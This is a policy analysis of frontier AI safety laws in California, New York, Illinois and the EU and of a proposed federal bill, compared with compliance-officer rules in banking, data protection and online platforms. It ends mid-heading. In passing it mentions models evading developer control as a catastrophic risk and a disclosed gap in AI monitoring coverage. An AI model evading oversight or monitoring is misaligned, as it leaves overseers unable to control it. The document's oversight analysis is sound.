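New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill originally applied to models above 10^26 operations with computing costs of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Like SB 1047, it required a published safety and security protocol. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists designating "senior compliance personnel" among the protocol's requirements. An inspector could have checked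 for this designation by reading the protocol.

A month after the bill passed, Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law that would require a large developer to identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer". Anthropic suggested covering companies with around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. "Primarily responsible" is better wording than "senior personnel" because it points to one person, so an investigator would know whom to ask first. It doesn't specify whether that person runs the risky work or monitors it.

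In the summer of 2025, a state legislature and a leading developer both supported naming someone responsible for compliance, but the laws that followed did not require it.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law applies mainly to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework.

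The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its protections, its use of outside testers and its security against theft. It covers only "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The definition does not include mass manipulation, which the EU code treats as a separate systemic risk.

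The ninth topic, "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", is all that remains of the officer clause, and the framework can satisfy it by describing a committee. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 despite this weaker requirement.

Companies also have an incentive to leave the compliance officer out of a binding policy. If a company commits to having an officer in its framework and the post then stays empty for a year, it may be in breach, while a competitor that never made the commitment would not be. A company that removes the post from its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

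A frontier developer with less revenue does not need a framework, but it must report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new frontier model, with basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that more legislation might then be necessary.

### New York's amendment

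Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

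The amendment replaced the original text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with one modelled on California's SB 53. The act now has the same thresholds as SB 53 and almost the same ten topics, including "internal governance practices". It no longer contains a duty to designate senior personnel, so law firms' summaries that mention only internal governance are correct.

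Hochul's stated objection was to vagueness, but "designate senior compliance personnel" is, if anything, more specific than "internal governance practices". New York seems to have dropped the clause because it adopted California's text nearly whole, not because anyone won an argument against it, so its removal isn't evidence that it was a bad idea.

New York made two changes that matter to an inspector. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. A large developer also cannot operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names a first, second and third point of contact. The first contact is responsible for receiving the government's inquiries but does not need to be senior, know anything about safety or work for the company. The state will publish a list of the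 companies that have filed, but not their contacts.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It can make rules and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could probably require companies to report who is responsible for their frameworks. Its power to order a company to appoint someone is more doubtful, because the statute mentions no such duty for a rule to implement.

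### The auditor's question in Illinois

Illinois reintroduced the provision on senior personnel in 2026, though in an unusual part of the law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The governor then signed it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as California and New York, and its framework covers the same ten topics. It also requires an annual independent audit.

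The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation". But no section of the Act requires the company to designate or empower anyone. The drafters apparently assumed that a company would already have such people, or would appoint them once it knew an auditor would check.

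If a company has nobody in the role, the auditor can record the absence, and the company must publish the report with any permitted redactions. The Illinois Act's penalties cover failures such as missing documents, misleading statements, skipped audits and breaches of the company's own framework, but not an empty post, unless the framework promised to fill it. Without such a promise, Illinois relies on the embarrassment of a published report to encourage companies to appoint an officer.

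The word "empowerment" still improves on SB 1047. An auditor who takes it seriously has to ask whether the senior person has the staff, information and authority to make the framework work, not just whether someone is listed on an organization chart. The rest of the phrase is less well drafted because "such implementation" has no clear antecedent, so an auditor will have to assume it means implementation of the framework.

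From January 1, 2027, the Act requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with three named contacts, as in New York. The duty to have a framework and the first audits begin a year later, on January 1, 2028. The Act sets no later start date for the reports that accompany new models, so during 2027 a large developer will have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice it will already have one for California.

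### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan group of representatives led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the same day. It had not advanced further by early September.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the states' revenue test. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Counting spending brings in well-funded laboratories that sell very little, which have only the lighter duties under the state laws.

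Large developers would have to publish a framework, file three contacts and hire an auditor every year. The audit clause closely follows Illinois's, but corrects the wording so that the senior personnel are responsible for "implementation of such framework". As in Illinois, the transparency provisions do not directly require developers to appoint these personnel. Very large developers would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their frameworks and governance are adequate, not only whether the developers follow them.

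A regulation could still require an officer. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. These must address internal governance, and the Under Secretary could plausibly require each framework to name a responsible officer. Supporters of the mandate may find it more realistic to ask for that one sentence in a regulation than to seek a change to the statute.

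The states might have less room to legislate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors have the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. A state law that only required a company to appoint a compliance officer would not obviously fall into any of these categories, but a company could argue that the officer exists to serve the transparency rules, and a court would have to decide.

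### China and South Korea

China requires AI providers to name people responsible for security, under rules that mainly address information security and unlawful content. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, including online AI services, to adopt internal security rules and designate someone responsible for network security. A provider whose public AI service could influence public opinion must also register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, and registration includes naming a person responsible for algorithm security. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI do not create a separate safety officer, and none of these rules requires a published policy on catastrophic risk.

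South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special safety duties for the largest systems, which are identified partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies responsible for these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to manage safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. These duties don't include appointing a safety officer or publishing a safety policy. Foreign companies above certain sizes that have no Korean office must appoint a domestic representative, similar to the EU's authorised representative.

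### A company with $2 billion in revenue

A hypothetical company earned $2 billion last year and has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations. It sells the model in the EU and in all three states.

In the EU, the model is at 30 times the threshold, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The company must have a copyright policy and either sign the code or show that its own methods are adequate. If it signs and wants the presumption under Measure 8.1, it needs an executive who monitors risk and does not run research or products.

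The company has three times the computing power and four times the revenue needed to count as a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. It must already have a published framework for California, and will need one for New York from January 2027 and for Illinois from January 2028. The required topics are almost identical, so one document written to New York's standard of detail could serve all three states. The company must also file its contacts in New York and Illinois from January 2027. None of the states will require it to appoint an officer, although an Illinois auditor will ask about senior personnel from 2028.

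Under the FRONTIER Act, the company easily passes the revenue test for a large developer, and it would qualify if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, or about $333 million a year. Whether it passes the $5 billion revenue test for a "very large" developer depends on its revenue over the last three years. If it earned $2 billion in each year, the total is $6 billion and it passes. If revenue instead doubled each year, from $500 million to $1 billion to $2 billion, the total is $3.5 billion and the company stays in the lower tier. To be very large, it must also have spent at least $10 billion, which is more than its total revenue in either case, though AI companies sometimes spend more than they earn.

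### A company with $80 million in revenue

The second company earned $80 million and trained its model with 4×10^25 operations. None of the American laws treats it as a frontier developer, because it used only 40% of the operations needed to qualify. It needs no framework, contacts or auditor, and the FRONTIER Act would not change that.

In the EU, the same model is at four times the threshold. The company must notify the Commission and either meet the systemic-risk duties or persuade the Commission that its model does not pose such a risk. It has a decent argument, since the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and wanted the Commission to apply these duties only to risks specific to the most advanced ones. Until the Commission agrees, the company has to meet some of the heaviest duties in Europe, even though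 it has no frontier duties in California.

The company would probably count as a small mid-cap, an EU category for businesses with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million. If it signs the code, it can therefore use the easier version of Measure 8.1, with one board member overseeing the risks and one executive monitoring them, but it still needs a framework.

The company's position in America could change without a new model, because the 10^26 threshold counts later training as well as the original run. If the company spends another 7×10^25 operations on improving its model, the total reaches 1.1×10^26 and it becomes a frontier developer. It must then produce the short public reports and incident reports, but not a framework, because its revenue is far below $500 million. If a large technology company buys it, the parent's revenue counts too, and the full framework duty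 applies. The company's revenue is already above the FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold, so once it passed 10^26 operations, only the spending test would keep it out of that Act's large tier.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have required the company to adopt a protocol and designate senior personnel if it had spent more than $10 million using its 4×10^25 operations to train somebody else's covered model further. SB 53 seems not to cover that case, since it counts the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

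### The rules compared

| Law or proposal | Status | Applies to | Must it name a person? | Must it write a policy? | Must it publish the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | In force | All general-purpose AI providers | No, though Article 54 requires an EU representative for most foreign providers | Yes, on copyright | No |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | An executive who monitors risk, to gain the presumption under Measure 8.1 | Yes | A summary, where necessary |
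| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and some further-trained versions | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | Yes | Yes, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Replaced in March 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Senior compliance personnel | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposal | Published in July 2025 | Companies with about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending | A primarily responsible corporate officer | Yes | Yes |
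| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | No | Yes | Yes, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Three contacts | Yes | Yes, with redactions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Contacts from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Three contacts; an auditor assesses the senior personnel | Yes | Yes, with redactions |
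| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Three contacts; an auditor assesses the senior personnel | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese rules | In force | Network operators, with registration for some public AI services | People responsible for network security and algorithm security | Internal security rules | No published policy on catastrophic risk |
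| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | For the safety duties, systems at 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | A domestic representative, for some foreign companies | Risk management arrangements, with results sent to the ministry | No |

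## How the duty works in banking and investment

Financial firms have had to name compliance officers and write compliance policies for more than twenty years. The American rule for investment advisers is the closest model for AI, because it requires little more than a written policy, a yearly review and a named officer. The American rules for funds and banks add protections for the officer and independent testing. Britain goes further and holds individual executives accountable for the parts of the business they run.

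### The investment adviser rule

An investment adviser manages other people's money, or advises on it, for a fee. Rule 206(4)-7 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, has applied to registered advisers since October 2004. An adviser may not give advice unless it has adopted and implemented written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent it and its staff from violating the Advisers Act, the 1940 law that governs the business. It must review the policies at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them.

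The SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, the release that explains the rule, names ten subjects the SEC expected policies to cover where relevant, such as how the firm values clients' holdings and how its staff trade for themselves. The SEC did not specify what all policies must contain, because it thought firms were too varied for a single list. A firm can spread its policies over several documents, and a small firm with few conflicts of interest can keep them simple.

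Inadequate policies violate the rule even if nobody has lost money. The SEC wanted to be able to act on weak controls before they harmed clients.

The rule is much less demanding about the officer. As reproduced in FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices*, it requires only that the officer be a "supervised person", roughly someone who works for the firm or under its supervision. According to the SEC's release, the officer should know the law and have enough seniority to compel others to follow the policies, but the rule itself does not mention seniority. It also allows the officer to hold other roles in the business, so the founder of a small firm can take the job. California's vetoed SB 1047 had the same weakness.

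SEC examiners check whether firms comply. According to the SEC's *Examiner Oversight of "Annual" Reviews Conducted by Advisers and Funds*, they judge a yearly review by whether it leaves the firm with policies that prevent problems, detect those that occur and correct them promptly. Advisers must keep every version of their policies from the past five years, along with records of their yearly reviews, which gives examiners good evidence to work with. The same requirement would help with AI companies that loosen a rule after breaking it, because an inspector could compare a company's conduct with the policy in force at the time.

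Some firms objected that a large company would gain little from putting one person in charge. The SEC replied that a single officer would coordinate compliance work that was scattered across the firm and would give examiners someone to contact. It also considered requiring outside compliance reviews but decided against them for the time being. Illinois has now taken almost exactly the reverse approach for AI, requiring outside audits but not a compliance officer.

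### Giving the board control of the officer

The SEC adopted a stronger rule for investment funds at the same time. A fund typically has no employees of its own. Outside firms run it, mainly its investment adviser, and their interests can differ from those of the fund's investors. Shortly before the SEC adopted the rule, investigators found that some advisers had let favoured clients trade rapidly in and out of funds at other investors' expense. In some cases compliance staff had raised the problem, but executives overruled them for business reasons. The SEC suspected that these staff had no access to the fund's directors, or felt unable to approach them.

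Rule 38a-1 gives a fund's board control over the compliance officer. The board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the officer's appointment and pay, and only the board can remove the officer. The officer reports to the board in writing every year and meets the independent directors at least once a year without managers present. The board also approves the policies, after finding that they are reasonably designed to prevent violations.

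The rule also forbids the fund's staff and its adviser to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the officer. If an AI law had the same clause, a head of product who told the officer that a 96 was "broadly in line with our target" might be breaking the law. The officer's yearly report must cover material weaknesses in the design of the policies as well as violations, according to FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices of certain investment companies*. Under such a rule, an AI provider's officer would have to report a useless set of test requests even if the model had passed.

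The SEC chose not to require that the compliance officer come from outside the adviser. It argued that an outsider would depend on information filtered through the adviser's senior managers, whereas an insider could hear directly from the trading desk. It also thought managers would be unlikely to consult an outsider before making a decision. The SEC accepted that an officer employed by the adviser has a conflict of interest, and relied on the board's control of the job to counter it. An inside officer seems the right choice for AI companies as well, because an outsider would struggle even to learn which tests the engineers had run.

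### The anti-money-laundering programme

Banks have a similar duty under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Section 5318(h) of title 31, as set out in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), requires a programme with internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, employee training and an independent audit function to test the programme. The regulation for banks, reproduced in QuickCEN's *Anti-money laundering program requirements for banks*, adds procedures for understanding who customers are and what they normally do. The bank's own staff may carry out the independent tests.

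The programme supports some specific duties. A bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, and it must generally report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more within 30 days of detecting it. The compliance officer therefore knows what the programme has to produce, and an examiner can count the late reports.

Bank supervisors such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regularly examine banks' compliance work. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, can impose civil penalties for wilful violations. The Justice Department can also prosecute.

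### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian group and the tenth-largest bank in the United States, became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It had all four parts of the programme. The IRS announcement of the plea, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), describes elements that "appeared adequate on paper". But from January 2018 to April 2024 the bank did not monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, and three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

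FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) explains how each part failed. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements, but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

From 2019 to 2023 the compliance officer reported to the board of TD's US parent company and to its audit committee. But the person who ran the technology for monitoring transactions reported to the group's global head of anti-money-laundering, and had only a "dotted line" to the officer. The officer was therefore responsible for the bank's compliance but did not control the system it depended on. FinCEN found no evidence that the officer ever raised this with the board.

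The bank also rewarded the officer for spending little. Senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", meaning the budget was not supposed to rise from year to year, and the officer's self-assessments listed staying within it as an accomplishment. In 2020 a report on the largest cash customers included a supposed clothing company that handled $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter, even during the pandemic. The officer's only comment was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly.

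Others shared the blame with the officer. The board of the US parent heard that understaffing was a root cause of the backlogs and did not act in time. When a senior executive called the programme's resources "really concerning" in 2019, the global head responded partly by looking for ways to make investigations less rigorous.

TD Bank's software raised an alert when transactions matched a suspicious pattern, but many patterns were missing or useless. In 2011 managers "paused" one that looked for large cash deposits by businesses, and it stayed off for at least a decade. In 2012 staff proposed monitoring domestic electronic transfers between banks, such as payroll and bill payments, but a senior manager refused.

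Some of TD's monitoring patterns covered a product only in name. TD monitored Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, with a pattern built for wire transfers. It raised an alert when an account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. Zelle's limits were $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. TD still cited these patterns to at least one regulator as examples of how it monitored Zelle, without describing their thresholds. An AI company could likewise set a danger threshold so high that no realistic test would reach it.

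The bank also missed its own deadlines. Its policy allowed 35 days to process a request to close a risky customer's account, but nearly 1,000 requests took longer in 2018. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion.

TD noticed in 2019 that criminals were depositing cash in the United States and withdrawing it from cash machines abroad. Over the next four years, it held one training session that mentioned the risk, in a single sentence, and only for some branches. Investigators also told branch staff to stop reporting certain customers for six months because an investigation was already open. Some staff concluded that the customers' activity must be acceptable.

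**The independent tests.** When internal auditors examined how the bank assessed its money-laundering risks, they checked whether controls existed but not whether anyone used them properly. Their reports to the audit committee generally did not highlight the money-laundering findings. The auditors still found some of the problems. In 2018 they noticed that the software did not cover every country the bank considered high-risk, and managers responded by approving only changes that would not produce more alerts. In 2020 the auditors found that half of the required reviews of the software's patterns had been outstanding for three years.

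People at several levels of TD knew about the gaps, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the bank's failure. Fixing the gaps would have cost money, and FinCEN found that the bank knowingly spent an order of magnitude less on this work than its peers.

TD Bank's fine and forfeiture to the Justice Department came to almost $1.89 billion. FinCEN announced a $1.3 billion penalty, and NYU Compliance & Enforcement records another $450 million from the OCC. The penalties partly overlap, and ABA Banking Journal's *United States v. TD Bank* puts the total at $3.1 billion, about sixteen months of the bank's profit at its 2023 rate.

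The restrictions on the bank's business may have hurt it as much as the fines. The OCC (2024) capped the bank's assets, and it also barred the bank from adding any product without the regulator's agreement until the bank improved its procedures. Independent monitors were to oversee the improvements for three years under the plea and four under FinCEN's settlement. For the first time, FinCEN also required a review of which employees had taken part in the failures or had not escalated them.

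The bank had replaced the officer by then. In July 2026, two former mid-level employees received prison sentences for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through its accounts (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). Remediation cost TD $561 million in 2026 and will continue in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026).

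Regulators also fined American Express $350 million, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. They said its bank's anti-money-laundering programme had failed to properly detect and report $13 billion in possibly illicit activity over about a decade.

### A proposal to overlook minor lapses

US regulators want to judge these programmes more by their results. At present, they mainly check whether a firm has the required parts, such as written policies and a compliance officer (DLA Piper, 2026). In April 2026 FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed a new standard, and the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that a firm would first have to establish a programme with the required parts, including an officer based in the United States, and then maintain it by carrying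 it out "in all material respects".

Under the proposal, once a bank has properly established its programme, bank regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank carries it out (FinCEN, 2026). The Federal Reserve would likewise concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

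Banks have reason to welcome this, since examiners can waste a lot of time on faults as minor as a missing signature. TD would presumably still have faced action, because leaving 92% of transactions unmonitored is a systemic failure on any reading. But TD's gaps began with decisions that looked minor, such as switching off monitoring for one pattern in what managers described as a temporary pause. If examiners have to wait until a lapse is serious, they may miss the chance to correct it while that is still easy.

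### Britain's named executives

After bank staff manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, a British parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded by creating the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Supporters of an AI mandate now make a similar complaint about accountability for model releases.

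A firm needs a regulator's approval before it can put someone in a senior management role, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of compliance. The regulator is either the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, and it can refuse the candidate or attach conditions. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the candidate will manage. Banks must also keep a map of how all the responsibilities fit together, which makes it less likely that nobody is responsible for a risky activity. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could still do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

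The regime therefore covers both the accountable executive and the compliance officer, with a separate statement for each. The American rules for advisers and banks cover only the compliance officer.

If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the senior manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but abandoned the idea in 2016 after the industry objected. Under the FCA's guidance, the regulator considers what the manager knew or should have known at the time, and does not judge with hindsight.

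In an AI law, the same test would help keep the compliance officer from becoming a scapegoat. A head of product who released the model at 96 would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps, while a compliance officer who had warned the board would have a strong defence.

British regulators have punished few senior managers under the regime. The first was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier running the bank's new computer system was ready. When TSB moved its customers to that system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA had to decide whether a technical executive had checked enough before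 a launch, and an AI regulator would face a similar question.

Both fines were for breaches of the regime's conduct rules, not of the separate duty to prevent breaches by the firm. The small number of cases is hard to interpret, because executives may be more careful now that a document ties them to a particular risk, or regulators may find it too hard to prove that an executive's steps to prevent a breach were unreasonable.

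The government thinks the regime costs too much. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reforms intended to halve the burden on firms. They include requiring advance approval for fewer roles and taking the yearly certification out of the statute so that regulators can design a lighter version. The larger changes need legislation. The regulators also proposed changes, with final rules planned for 2026. Firms can already fill a senior role temporarily for up to 12 weeks without approval, and under the regulators' proposals they would only have to apply for approval within that time. They would also get longer to file updated statements. The proposals would reduce paperwork but keep the "reasonable steps" test for holding executives responsible for what they run.

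### What carries over to AI

The most useful thing an AI law could borrow from the adviser rule is that an inadequate policy is itself a violation. If the law required a policy "reasonably designed" to prevent catastrophic harm, a company whose policy committed it to almost nothing would be in breach from the first day. This matters more for AI than for finance because TD could pay its fines and spend years correcting its failures, but nobody could undo the harm if a model helped someone release a deadly virus.

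The hard part is deciding what is reasonable. An adviser's policies have to prevent violations of a 1940 statute, which the courts and the SEC had spent six decades interpreting before the SEC adopted the rule. An AI inspector deciding whether blocking 99 of every 100 dangerous requests is reasonable has no similar history to consult. The British test would have the same problem, because people judge reasonable steps largely by what competent colleagues do, and very few people have done this job. At first, an inspector could probably prove only obvious cases, such as a company that ran no tests.

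The fund rule's protections would carry over to AI companies almost unchanged, because a board needs no technical knowledge to control a compliance officer's pay and dismissal. But the rule relies on independent directors, and an AI company's founders may control its board, so a lawmaker who copies the rule would also have to specify who counts as independent.

TD's case suggests questions an inspector could ask an AI company, starting with how much activity its monitoring covers. OpenAI has disclosed a gap in its monitoring, but an inspector would want to know what percentage of runs the monitoring missed. The inspector should also ask whether the compliance officer controls the monitoring system or only receives reports from it, and whether the officer's budget has grown as fast as the company's use of its models. A regulator could ask these questions without waiting for better science.

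The regulator's power over the company is harder to copy for AI. A bank needs a licence, so the OCC could stop TD from growing and from selling new products. American AI companies don't need a licence to release a model. The closest equivalent is New York's upcoming disclosure statement, which is only a form. Britain's approval of individuals also depends on licensing, because a firm that ignores the regulator can lose its permission to do business. So few companies develop frontier AI that a regulator could easily interview every proposed compliance officer, but it would need staff who could judge whether a candidate was suitable.

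Large American banks also have supervisors who work on site all year, which is what ARI wants for AI. These supervisors don't always get problems fixed quickly. Federal regulators and TD's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's monitoring, but the gaps lasted for a decade. Still, FinCEN found that TD began to deal with its largest gaps only after one of its regulators learned of them. A state office that reads an AI company's framework once a year would be much less likely to learn of such a gap.

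## How the duty works in data protection, online platforms, aviation and medical products

Outside finance, lawmakers have designed the officer's job in different ways. EU data protection law bars a company from telling its officer how to do the job. India's rules for online platforms make the officer personally liable. American aviation law gives the main duty to whoever controls the money and the staff, and European law on medical products specifies what the officer must have studied.

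### The data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 37 requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer. The same requirement applies to organisations whose core activities require "regular and systematic monitoring" of people on a large scale, or large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, and must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice.

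Under Article 39, the officer advises the company, monitors whether it follows the law and its own policies, and deals with the regulator. The officer does not decide how the company uses data. For example, the company itself must assess the likely impact of risky processing before starting it, and the officer only advises. If the company breaks the law, it pays the fine, and guidance from the EU's data protection authorities states that the officer is not personally responsible.

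Article 38 protects the officer's independence. The company must involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue concerning personal data, and must provide the resources and access the job requires. It may not give the officer instructions about these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest management level.

If an AI law had the same rules, the head of product could not order the compliance officer to record the 96 as a pass, and the company could not cut the officer's bonus for objecting. The product team would also have to involve the officer early, rather than leave the officer to hear about the result by chance. But the head of product could still release the model, because Article 38 protects the officer's opinion but doesn't require anyone to follow it.

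### Dismissal and the Leistritz case

An employer that wants to get rid of an inconvenient officer will rarely give that as the reason. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, who was also its head of legal affairs, less than six months after hiring her. It said it was reorganising and would outsource both functions. German law allowed a company to dismiss such an officer only for "just cause", a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The lower courts ruled that a reorganisation didn't qualify.

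Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a country could protect officers more strictly than the GDPR does. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU held that it could. The GDPR prohibits only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks, but countries may add protection against other dismissals. However, they may not require a company to keep an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or does not do the job properly. The German court then ruled in the officer's favour.

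The GDPR's rule is fairly weak, because the officer may have to prove that a reorganisation was a pretext. The German rule avoids disputes over pretext but makes it hard for a company to change its arrangements for honest reasons. Some German legal scholars objected that it put economic pressure on companies to keep whoever they first appointed. In the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, a law that copied only the GDPR's wording would leave the officer with much less protection than in Germany.

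### Conflicts of interest and the X-FAB case

The GDPR lets a data protection officer do other work as long as it does not create a conflict of interest. X-FAB, a German company, had appointed the chair of its works council, which represents employees, as its data protection officer. It removed him in 2017 at the request of the regional data protection regulator. He sued, and X-FAB argued that nobody could do both jobs.

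The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) sets the test for when a data protection officer has a conflict of interest. The officer may not hold another role that involves "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the officer has to review those decisions independently. National courts must apply the test case by case, considering how the company is organised. The CJEU added that national dismissal rules must not keep an officer with a conflict of interest in the post. In June 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that chairing a works council was normally incompatible with being the data protection officer, since the council decides which employee data it will demand and how it will use them.

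This test depends on what a person decides, so a company can't avoid it by choosing a different job title. At an AI company, it would clearly exclude the head of product. It might also exclude a safety researcher who had written the 100 test requests, even one with nothing to gain from the launch, because they would be checking their own work. The EU code's officer is more likely to have this problem than a data protection officer, because the role includes carrying out risk assessments as well as monitoring.

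The Belgian regulator applied the rule strictly in April 2020, when it fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer was also its director of audit, risk and compliance. Proximus argued that these roles were only advisory. The regulator replied that the head of a department decides how that department uses personal data, and so cannot independently check that use. In 2022 the Berlin regulator announced a €525,000 fine against an online retail company whose officer also managed two firms that processed its customers' data. The company had received a warning the year before and had left the officer in place.

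### The compliance function for large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children and public health. Article 41 requires each provider to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has one or more compliance officers.

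Article 41 is more specific than the GDPR about the officer's rank, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager with "distinct responsibility" for the function and must report directly to the management body. The function must have enough authority, stature and resources to do its job. The company gives the head's name to the Commission and the national regulator.

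Article 41 requires the management body's approval to remove the head of compliance, but it does not restrict the reasons for removal or prohibit giving the head of compliance instructions. The approval requirement helps if the head of product wants the head of compliance removed, but not if the whole management body does. The American fund rule is stronger because a majority of the independent directors must agree to the appointment.

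Article 41 also requires the management body itself to approve and review the company's risk policies at least once a year, take an active part in decisions about risk, and make sure that enough resources go to managing it. The GDPR has no comparable list of duties for management. Directors who were legally required to spend time looking for problems would find it harder to argue, after an accident, that nobody had told them about one.

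The article's description of the officer's tasks is less satisfactory. Compliance officers must monitor the company, advise it and organise its independent audit, but they must also "ensure" that it identifies its risks and takes effective measures against them. Ensuring this requires the authority to give orders to the engineers, which an officer independent of operations usually lacks.

### Whether the Digital Services Act covers AI

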